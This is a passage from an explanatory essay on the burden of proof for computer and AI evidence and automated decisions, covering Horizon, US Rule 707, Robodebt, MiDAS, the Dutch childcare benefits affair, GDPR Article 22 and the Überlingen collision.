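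The amendment had no exemptions. If a drugs prosecution relied on phone records, bank statements and number-plate camera readings, the prosecutor would need evidence about each system, even if nobody disputed any of them.

This work would not help Daniel much, because somebody from the supplier could truthfully certify that the software was operating properly. A program can work exactly as its designers intended and still produce five wrong matches for every right one. Section 69 suits accounting software better, since an accounting program that gets the balance wrong is plainly not working.

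### Examining only disputed evidence

Chakrabarti withdrew that amendment and proposed a different one in March, which would have abolished the presumption without restoring section 69. According to Parallel Parliament, it would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable. Rules of court would have had to give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence and list what judges should consider in assessing it.

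This is much less burdensome than section 69, because undisputed phone records and bank statements are admitted without any proof. It is also better for Daniel, who would need only a reasonable ground for challenge rather than evidence of a malfunction. The number of wrong matches in a search of 500,000 photographs ought to count as such a ground. The prosecutor would then presumably have to satisfy the court that the match was reliable.

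The amendment has two weaknesses. It doesn't help defendants who don't know there is anything to challenge, and many sub-postmasters didn't know when they pleaded guilty. The test also applies to defence evidence, so if Daniel offered a bus company's record of his travel card to show that he was across town, and the prosecutor reasonably challenged it, he might have to vouch for a computer he had never seen. The Law Commission had made the same complaint about section 69.

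Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, supported the amendment by citing other countries' rules, which the minister had described in a letter to him. He said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on their output, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. He added that criminal justice in those countries had not stopped functioning.

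The comparison is fair evidence that a stricter rule would be workable. It is weaker evidence that stricter rules prevent wrongful convictions, because one-line descriptions of the rules don't show how strictly courts apply them. Checking that nobody had altered a record would not have helped the sub-postmasters, because their Horizon printouts were genuine but could still be wrong. Testing before use might have helped if the tests had included the rare combinations of events that triggered Horizon's faults.

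### Court rules instead of a statute

Chakrabarti withdrew the March amendment too. Arbuthnot had met the minister and believed she was determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Chakrabarti accepted this and said that much would depend on the details of the rules and of guidance for prosecutors.

Other supporters had doubts. According to Parallel Parliament, Arbuthnot complained that the plan left in place the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable, and he asked for changes to the civil rules as well. Baroness Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and wanted the presumption examined more carefully later. Lord Beamish suspected that the government had put its 2025 consultation in the "too hard to deal with" category.

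The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) record that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish, in every case with computer evidence, that the computer was working correctly. That concern is a good argument against the February amendment but not against the March one, which required proof only after a reasonable challenge.

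The committee then approved, with adjustments, some changes to the hearsay rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it says. According to Parallel Parliament, Arbuthnot had argued in February that all computer evidence is hearsay. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the changes more modestly, as encouraging compliance with "existing statutory conditions for admissibility".

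Those conditions are in sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 covers business records and requires, among other things, that whoever supplied the information could reasonably be supposed to have had personal knowledge of it. Section 129 applies when a machine's statement depends on information from a person, and requires proof that the information was accurate. It expressly does not affect the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set.

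Better compliance with section 129 could help Ruth, because a prosecutor might have to prove that her employer had reported her March wages accurately. But the section concerns the information people put into a computer, and Horizon could produce a wrong balance from correct entries. In Daniel's case, the prosecutor might have to prove that the photograph filed under his name was of him, but that would not show how often the software matches photographs of different people.

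Even these changes did not appear in the next set of rules. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, do not amend the part on hearsay or add a rule on computer evidence. The committee also agreed, at its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), that it could not use procedure rules to decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. By the same reasoning, it probably could not abolish a common-law presumption, so that would take a statute or a decision of the higher courts.

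### America's proposed Rule 707

American federal courts instead require a party offering computer output to give enough evidence for a jury to find that the process produces an accurate result. A written certificate can often meet this requirement. Expert witnesses face a stricter test under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts, and that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably.

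A party might therefore avoid the stricter test by not calling an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a witness who presents a facial-recognition result but only "pressed the button". If an expert had compared the faces and given the same opinion, the judge would have had to examine the method.

The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap, and the judiciary published it for comment in August 2025. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that the rule would apply Rule 702's four requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if that evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

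Under this version, the prosecutor would have to show that the software's method was reliable and had worked reliably on this image. Daniel would not have to prove anything first. Text messages and ordinary photographs would mostly fall outside the rule, because a person who repeated a text message would not be giving an expert opinion.

### Objections, and Roth's replies

LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the proposed rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. That is true when an expert relies on the analysis, but the proposal is for cases where no expert appears.

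Others thought it premature. One objection in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) was that nobody knew of a case in which a party had offered the conclusions of generative AI without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already offering AI evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases. Both claims could be true, because the first covered only generative AI, and some AI, such as facial-recognition software, does not generate text or images.

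The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint to the Bar Association's. It argues that the rule would probably encourage people to offer unreliable evidence, because lawyers might well read the rule as official permission to replace an expert with a machine.

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered this kind of concern in a letter to the committee in February 2026. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* describes her suggestions as especially influential. She argued that parties can already use AI evidence without an expert. If so, Rule 707 would put a condition on something the law now allows, which seems unlikely to make bad evidence easier to admit. The rule could still make the practice more common by drawing attention to it.

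Roth agreed with critics that "machine-generated evidence" was imprecise, and suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. The new term better describes what needs checking, because it covers Horizon's calculation that a branch was short of cash but not a text message stored on a phone.

Many people also found the exemption for simple instruments vague and unnecessary. A thermometer is plainly simple, but lawyers could argue about whether a breath-testing machine is, since it relies on software.

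### The redraft of May 2026

After the comments, the committee rewrote the rule to cover only artificial intelligence. The new version ordinarily requires whoever offers the evidence to provide an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The other side must get reasonable notice. The new version also replaces the exemption for simple instruments with one for facts that a judge may accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them.

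This version gives Daniel the most protection. The prosecutor would have to find an expert before the trial. Under the draft's explanatory note, the judge should consider whether the software's training photographs adequately represent people like Daniel, whether independent evaluators have had access to the software, and whether Daniel's lawyers have enough information about how it works. Tests on clear passport photographs would count for less if the shop's camera produced a blurred image from above.

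The note adds that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the method has not been shown to be reliable. That could exclude most modern facial recognition, because its developers cannot fully explain individual matches. But the prosecutor could still show reliability by having an expert describe how the system was trained and point to studies showing a low error rate.

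Judges would need to consider whether an error rate is low enough for the number of comparisons the software makes. Suppose a supplier tests its software on 3,000 pairs of strangers' faces and finds no wrong matches. By the rule of three, the error rate is probably below 0.1%. But at a rate of 0.1%, a search of 500,000 photographs would produce an average of 500 wrong matches. To show that such a search would produce no more than one on average, the supplier would need to run 1.5 million comparisons without a mistake.

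Once the expert has satisfied the judge at the hearing, the prosecutor could present the match to the jury at trial without calling her again, and Daniel's lawyer cannot cross-examine software. The note therefore suggests that judges consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Such a warning might help a little, as teaching students about automation bias did in Skitka's second experiment.

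The new focus on AI has a serious drawback, which is that the draft would probably not cover Horizon. It defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, whereas Horizon added up transactions. The published version might have covered Horizon, because working out a branch's balance from thousands of entries resembles an accountant's job. Roth's wording would have kept such software within the rule while still excluding stored messages.

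The committee decided on 7 May not to publish the redraft for comment yet and to ask technical experts about it in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

### The October meeting

The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026 and began with a panel on deepfakes, which are convincing fabrications made with AI. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, doubted that a scientific method for detecting AI images would ever exist. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot tell media made by recent models from authentic material.

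The committee has a separate working draft for this problem, Rule 901(c), which places the burdens much as the English presumption does. Anyone who claims that a recording is an AI fabrication must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the recording must then prove that it is more likely than not authentic. If Daniel said that the shop's video was fake, he would have to produce evidence first, even though the prosecutor would have to do so on the reliability of the match.

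Default trust is easier to defend here, because most recordings are genuine. In a Federal Judicial Center survey, only 15 of 931 federal judges who responded said that a litigant had challenged a recording as a deepfake. But the survey would miss fakes that nobody noticed. Brinsa describes a federal indictment in Texas based on recordings that an informant had fabricated, though nobody has established that he used AI. The fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction.

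The draft could also leave challengers without the evidence they need. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed eight signs that could support a challenge, such as missing metadata and gaps in the record of who handled a file. Brinsa points out that at least six concern the file's history or outside circumstances, not what anyone can see or hear in the recording. Whoever made the recording usually holds that history, just as Fujitsu held Horizon's error logs.

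Neither draft has become a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. The parent committee, which would have to approve a new draft for publication, next meets on 5 January 2027.

### Treating AI statements as hearsay

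Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has proposed extending the hearsay rule to statements by AI and using the rule's exceptions to decide which ones a court should admit. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) summarises the proposal. Bellin notes that no American rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a human bystander had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would usually keep it out.

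The officer then could not simply repeat the software's match to the jury. The prosecutor would have to find a hearsay exception or call an expert. The advantage is that judges already know the hearsay rules well. The Advisory Committee doubts that the rules fit, because the usual cure for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker in court, and nobody can cross-examine an AI. But courts admit some hearsay from people who never testify, so the more important issue is whether the exceptions pick out reliable software. Courts often accept a company's routine records, for example, and Horizon's unreliable figures were routine records.

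The table compares the designs that deal with reliability.

| Design | What triggers scrutiny | Who must prove what | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present English presumption | Evidence that the computer may not have been working | The challenger produces that evidence, then the other side proves that it was working | Any computer, until somebody has such evidence |
| February amendment (section 69) | Any use of a computer record | The party using the record shows that the computer was working | Nothing |
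| March amendment | A reasonable challenge | The party using the record satisfies the court that it is reliable | Undisputed evidence |
| Rule 707 as published | Expert-like machine output without an expert | The party offering it proves that it is reliable | Simple scientific instruments |
| Rule 707 as redrafted | Expert-like AI output without an expert | The party offering it proves the same, ordinarily through an expert | Software that is not AI, and facts beyond reasonable dispute |
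| Bellin's hearsay rule | Testimony about what an AI stated | The party offering it shows that an exception applies | Software that is not AI |

### Getting access to the evidence

Kidron asked the minister how a person harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system. Moving the burden of proof does not fully solve that problem. Nobody had told the court at Seema Misra's trial about known faults, so the Fujitsu engineer might have satisfied a judge even under the March amendment.

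The best available design would therefore combine the March amendment's trigger with the list of considerations in the American redraft, and apply both to all software that reaches conclusions. Courts would admit undisputed records without proof. An organisation that regularly uses a system's conclusions in court would have to keep a file of the system's known faults, test results and error rates, and give it to every defendant before they enter a plea. This would put defendants in a much better position to decide whether to challenge the evidence or plead guilty.

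This would also partly address the Rule Committee's worry about cost, because the organisation could prepare the file once for each system and update it. If that cost £50,000 and the system featured in 1,000 prosecutions, it would add £50 to each. A small shop that uses its till records in court once a decade could reasonably be exempt until somebody challenged the records. An organisation could still conceal faults, as Elkington's criticism of section 69 suggests, so a judge would need the power to exclude the evidence if the file proved incomplete.

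## Who must prove that an automated decision about a person is wrong?

Most people who dispute a benefit decision never reach a criminal court, so the rules of evidence there do little to protect them. The agency decides the matter itself, and its decision stands unless the person gets it changed. An agency can therefore shift the burden of proof without saying so, by issuing a decision based on a computer's flag, asking the person for records that would disprove it, and treating silence as confirmation.

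Suppose the agency tells Ruth in November that it overpaid her in March, and gives her 14 days to send her payslips. She may have thrown them away, and her employer may have closed. If she doesn't reply, the agency records the debt as undisputed. The law may still require the agency to prove the debt, but in practice Ruth will pay unless she can produce evidence.

A person's failure to answer a letter about a debt can be weak evidence that they owe the money. Suppose half the people an automated system flags owe nothing, and that 80% of those who owe money ignore the letter, compared with 60% of those who don't. Then 57% of the people who don't reply owe money, compared with 50% of everyone flagged. If a letter went to an old address, the agency has learned nothing from the lack of a reply.

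### Robodebt

Australia's government used all three steps in Robodebt, an automated debt-collection scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. The tax office knew what employers had paid each person over a year, but the person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the program divided the annual figure evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported their income and invited them to rebut this. If they failed, it demanded repayment.

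A simplified example shows how this could create a debt that a person did not owe. Mia works full time for 13 fortnights of the year, earning A$2,000 in each, and studies for the other 13. She claims a benefit only while she is studying. It pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 in that fortnight. She earns nothing while studying, tells the department so, and correctly receives the full A$600.

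The tax office's figure for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Someone earning that much would lose A$400 of the benefit, so the program calculates that the department overpaid Mia by 13 × A$400, or A$5,200. A 10% penalty brings the bill to A$5,720, although Mia owes nothing.

Averaging income is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. But The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that many people on benefits don't, and that averaging is especially likely to misjudge students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

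A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection published by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, includes the Commission's account of how compliance officers used to examine the file, and could ask employers for information, before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, the tax figures were enough to raise a debt unless the person supplied something to contradict them, sometimes about work done five years earlier. The Commission thought this plainly unreasonable, since nobody had warned people to keep such records. A whistleblower also reported that officers could not check the program's results against evidence people had already sent in.

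The pilot should have stopped the scheme, because it suggested that about 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts based on averaging, and those debts were probably inaccurate.

The case of a woman named Amato shows that failing to dispute a debt did not necessarily mean accepting it. InnovationAus reports that the department wrote to her old address, and that she learned of her alleged debt only when the government took her entire tax refund of A$1,709. In 2019, a week before a hearing, the government conceded that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were all unlawful.

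According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge called it "a massive failure of public administration" and held that a state must have a proper legal basis for a debt before it demands payment. He gave particular weight to the gap in resources and information between the government and the people it was billing.

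The data matching was still useful for finding cases to look into. In the same judgment, about 202,000 other people had debts that the department had worked out from payslips, bank statements and similar records, and the judge thought their claims against the government were weak. A mismatch was a good reason to ask somebody a question, but the department went wrong by treating it as proof of a debt.

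Outside scrutiny failed partly because officials misled the people responsible for it. The department in charge of social security policy had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found that two senior officials had engaged in corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman.

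Compensation has come in two rounds, on top of the refunds. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records payments of about A$112 million in 2022 and another A$475 million that the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. Fixed payments from the second round are due between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share the A$475 million, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each.

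Here too, people who did not respond would get nothing. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) required them to register, and the 125,000 who did are fewer than a third of the number the government had unlawfully billed.

SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The withdrawn debts and the two settlements add up to about that much, so most of the cost appears to be money the government had no right to claim.

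### When nobody has the records

Income apportionment, an older Australian method, raises a harder question about missing evidence. When a payslip covered a different period from the person's fortnightly reporting period, officials spread the pay evenly over the days on the payslip, including days the person might not have worked. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) reports that the method affected more than 5.3 million debts, worth A$4.31 billion, before it ended in 2020. In an internal sample, officials had overcharged 64% of people and undercharged 29%.

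The government conceded that apportionment was unlawful, but it wanted to recalculate the debts, which were 19 years old on average. In a test case brought by Chaplin, two of three Federal Court judges largely approved its new method in July 2025. They also suggested that a person might have to produce evidence against a debt if the overpayment seemed to result from their own wrongdoing, which could include accidental under-reporting. The third judge objected that the department could then reassess a debt after the evidence had disappeared, leaving the person with no way to disprove it.

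The majority had a real problem to solve, because if the agency lost whenever records were missing, someone who had hidden income could benefit from throwing away their payslips. But the agency, not the claimant, chooses when to investigate. It seems fairer to shift the burden to the claimant only if the agency has evidence of concealment beyond the mismatch and asks for the records while an ordinary person would still have them.

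Australia's High Court dismissed Chaplin's appeal in June 2026. Australasian Lawyer's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case* (2026) explains that if an official can't tell when somebody earned their income, the income counts in the fortnight in which the official is satisfied that they received it. This is a better default than averaging because a bank statement can show when a payment was made, but it can reduce a claimant's benefit by more. Under Mia's benefit rules, receiving A$1,200 in one fortnight would cost her A$500, whereas receiving A$600 in each of two fortnights would cost her A$400.

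The government has also set up a scheme that pays people up to A$600 for each eligible debt affected by apportionment, according to the Department of Social Services' *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision* (2026).

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Robodebt mostly issued debt claims, while a Michigan program called MiDAS issued findings of fraud. The state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013 and for almost two years let it make these findings with no human review.

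MiDAS looked for differences between what employers and claimants had reported. Like Robodebt, it could create a difference by averaging, in this case by spreading a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks of the quarter. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the program recorded a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest.

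The state's first review covered 22,427 of these automatic findings and found that 93% were wrong. A fuller review in 2017 found errors in 85% of 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone. Human involvement helped, but 44% of another 22,589 findings with some staff input were still wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a class action.

Such a severe penalty should have required much better evidence. If the agency wrongly accuses someone of taking US$1,000, the mistake costs that person US$5,000 including the penalty, while missing a real US$1,000 overpayment costs the state only that amount. On those figures alone, a finding should be at least 83% likely to be right before it takes effect. Even in the more favourable review, only 15% of the automatic findings were right.

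### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked afterwards whether they had been entitled to it. Harsh rules for recovering the money caused much of the harm to families. From 2013 the administration used a self-learning program to score applications for risk, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials did not learn why a particular family had received a high score.

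A parent under review had to prove that they had paid their own share of the childcare costs. Suppose a family received €12,000 towards fees of €13,000 but could document only €800 of the €1,000 it was supposed to pay. Until October 2019, officials and courts read the law strictly, so the family could lose the whole €12,000 rather than an amount proportional to the missing €200. Officials could also label parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and then refuse them an ordinary repayment plan.

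A Dutch parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, and found that in 2018 the administration's systems still held dual-nationality records for 1.4 million people.

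The risk score was only partly to blame. Many families came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating their childminding agency, not because of the score. The score and the recovery rules did, however, make each other worse. A rough method of choosing files is tolerable if a mistake means an hour of paperwork for a family, but dangerous if a missing receipt can cost them a year's allowance.

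### Presuming that people are dishonest

An agency that presumes a fraud flag is correct presumes that the person is dishonest. If the agency presumes that Ruth's employer reported her wages accurately, she may have to repay some money. Presuming that she committed fraud also means presuming that she knew her declaration was false, and a wage file contains no evidence of that.

Governments in Michigan, the Netherlands and Australia all presumed that people were at fault. Michigan took a missed questionnaire as proof of intent, and Dutch officials could attach a label of intent to an unpaid debt. The 10% penalty in Australia's Robodebt scheme required a finding that the person had failed to report a change in income. The Royal Commission's report, as excerpted by Self Employed Australia, criticises lawyers for assuming that any debt produced by averaging resulted from such a failure.

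*Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) argues that organisations neglect the harm of distrusting honest people because it is harder to count than the money lost by trusting dishonest ones. A benefit agency can estimate how much fraud it missed, but its accounts don't include the honest people who skipped meals, felt like criminals, or stopped claiming benefits they were entitled to.

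This kind of distrust can also keep managers from noticing their own mistakes. If they believe that many claimants cheat, they will see a large number of fraud findings as success. In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, only 16% of the software's flags were correct. A manager who thought that 30% of claimants were cheats would put the figure at 89%. She could discover her mistake by checking how many claims the software flags, which is about 6% rather than the 32% she should expect. She is unlikely to make that comparison if her department judges her on savings.

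Knowles and colleagues add that people who are refused a chance can't show that they would have used it honestly. An agency that stops a suspect's payments never learns whether she would have reported her next wage correctly. They suggest looking for more evidence in doubtful cases, passing some of them to a person, and giving a random share of borderline people the benefit of the doubt to see how they behave. More evidence would be enough in Ruth's case, because asking how many weeks the employer's figure covered would clear her.

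They also propose that such treatment helps explain why much of the public distrusts AI. This is plausible, but they present it as an exploratory theory and don't test it. Their case for counting the harm doesn't depend on this theory. An agency should still count the fraud it would miss by being more trusting, since that money could have gone to other claimants.

### Why courts presume that officials acted properly

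Governments need some deference to function. Courts in many countries presume that official acts are regular, meaning that the official had the authority to act and followed the required steps. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), the US Supreme Court held that courts presume this of public officers unless clear evidence shows otherwise.

If an agency that makes 5 million decisions a year had to spend ten minutes proving that each letter was properly authorised and posted, it would need about 500 extra staff. This would be a waste of money, because nearly all of the letters were in order. The presumption is also narrow. It helps to show that an official was entitled to decide Ruth's case and took the right steps, but does little to show how much she earned in March.

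That reasoning also applies to routine software steps that seldom go wrong and that the agency records in a form the other side can inspect. A court could reasonably presume that the agency ran the approved version of its program on 3 November, used the wage file from the tax office, and sent the letter that afternoon. If Ruth has evidence that the letter never arrived, the agency can produce its log.

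The case for deferring to officials does not carry over to the rule inside a program. Robodebt's software did what its designers intended, but its income averaging was still unlawful. Courts defer to officials partly because proving thousands of separate acts would be too burdensome, but an agency has to justify a formula only once, however many people it applies to. Automation therefore weakens the case for deference on the formula, where a mistake would do the most harm.

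Deference to automated decisions can also be one-sided. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive his interest if he paid a lump sum by a certain date. He paid, and the tax office later demanded the interest. Two of three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. Australia's social security law avoids this problem by treating a computer's decisions as those of the head of the department. Other laws should do the same, because a government should not be able to disown computer-generated letters that favour citizens while enforcing those that don't.

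### Laws on decisions made by machine alone

European data protection law starts from default distrust. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a general ban, so people are protected even if they never invoke it. An organisation may let a machine decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person contest the decision, give their point of view and have a human intervene.

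The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, which is to have somebody approve whatever the computer proposes. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warned of this rubber-stamping in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, and the evidence on human reviewers supports the warning.

The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it. The ruling probably matters for benefits too, because an agency could not easily escape Article 22 by buying fraud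 scores from a company and having a clerk act on them.

Britain inherited Article 22 but has moved to default trust. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally let a machine take significant decisions alone, as long as they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health information. A decision counts as solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved, so having a clerk click to approve it should not be enough to avoid these safeguards.

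The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of a package of amendments to digital laws. It would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make them, but only on the three existing grounds. It would also clarify that a company can rely on the contract ground even if a person could have made the decision instead. The present Article 22 applies until the European Parliament and the member states' governments both agree to new wording and it takes effect.

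### What Ruth could demand

The table assumes that the agency's software raised Ruth's debt and began deducting money with no official involved.

| Rule | May the software decide alone? | What Ruth could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 as it stands | Only if a law authorises it, since she has no contract with the agency and did not consent | Proof of that legal authority, and whatever safeguards the law contains |
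| Article 22 as the Commission would reword it | The same, because the main change concerns contracts | The same |
| British Act of 2025 | Yes, with tighter limits if the decision uses health data | Notice of the decision, a chance to explain, a human to intervene and a way to contest it |

The opposite defaults differ less than they seem to. Most European countries could pass a law authorising the agency's software, and Germany already allows fully automated decisions on social benefits. German law usefully requires the authority to take account of relevant facts that the person supplies and the automatic process would have missed, such as Ruth's five-week month. The main advantage of the European default is that somebody has to defend the software in public before the agency can use it.

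None of these rules settles who must prove the debt. If Ruth asked for human intervention, a British official could look at the same two figures and ask for her payslips again. A right to explain may also have little effect. Knowles and colleagues note that people can add a correction of up to 200 words to their credit file, but know of no system that automatically takes these notes into account.

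Other parts of data protection law help more with the burden of proof. In Britain and the EU, an organisation must be able to show that it takes reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. If Ruth disputes the wage figure, she can ask the agency to stop using it while it checks, although it may be able to refuse on grounds of important public interest.

British benefits law has a better principle for deciding who should find the evidence. In *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), Baroness Hale described a benefit claim as a joint investigation. Claimants must supply what they know, but the department must trace information that it can get and they cannot. Under this principle, Ruth would have to say that she worked a five-week month, and the agency would have to ask her employer which weeks the figure covered.

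She would also need her money in the meantime. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that, where the law allows, the agency should not start or continue recovering a debt while somebody is disputing it. It also called for published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine, and for a six-year limit on court action to recover old debts. The government had not introduced that limit by July 2025. The pause in recovery would probably help Ruth more than any of the rights in the table, because she could pay her rent while the agency checked whether she owed anything.

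## Who has the last word when a human and a machine disagree?

An official who doubts a flag on Ruth's file can usually set it aside until the employer answers a letter. A pilot or a missile battery crew may have less than a minute to respond, so someone has to decide beforehand whether the human's decision or the machine's takes priority.

The two basic arrangements are management by consent, in which the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if a person approves, and management by exception, in which the machine acts unless a person objects. If the person does nothing, the machine acts only under management by exception. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 scale of ten levels of automation includes both. At level five the computer acts if the person approves, and at level six it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time.

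### When there is too little time to object

Consider again the official who has eight hours for 60 flags and needs 20 minutes to check each one. Suppose the deductions now go ahead at five o'clock unless she objects. She can check 24, since letting a deduction through takes no time, but the other 36 take effect unread. With 84% of flags wrong, as in the earlier example, about 30 of those 36 claimants lose money by mistake, even if she judges every file she reads correctly. If she had ten minutes instead of a day, she couldn't finish a single check, and the software would in effect be deciding alone.

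The chance that a person stops a wrong action is the chance that she finishes checking in time, multiplied by the chance that she then recognises the mistake. As the time allowed shrinks, the chance of finishing falls towards zero, and management by exception becomes full delegation, however well trained she is.

Under management by consent, the 36 unread deductions would wait. With another 36 added each working day, 360 would be waiting after ten days. The agency would be failing to collect real overpayments, and the official would be under pressure to approve files without reading them. Some actions, such as intercepting a missile, are also useless if they come late.

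Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared management by consent, management by exception and manual control in a 2002 experiment in which 12 people each controlled one, two or four simulated drones. Participants performed clearly better under management by consent than under the other two, but the sample is so small that the result is suggestive at best.

Airline pilots told Olson and Sarter that they generally preferred automation to wait for their consent, but were more willing to let it act first when they were busy, short of time or doing something less critical. However, a busy pilot is also less likely to notice an action she should stop.

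Requiring consent is a weak safeguard if the person approving doesn't know everything the machine will do. Olson and Sarter tested this in 2001 with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In every descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry it out in the wrong way. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. Among the automation's errors, they were most likely to miss those in which it did more than they expected.

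### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane were on course to collide at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was handling two workstations alone, noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Within seconds, the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed the system, but the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who repeated his instruction because he didn't know what the system had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

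Germany's accident investigators found that the rules were partly to blame. The Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as a more important protection against collision than the automatic system, and international guidance was incomplete and partly contradictory. Seventeen months earlier, a Japan Airlines crew had also obeyed a controller instead of the automatic system. Their plane narrowly missed another airliner, and the violent manoeuvre to avoid it injured about 100 people.

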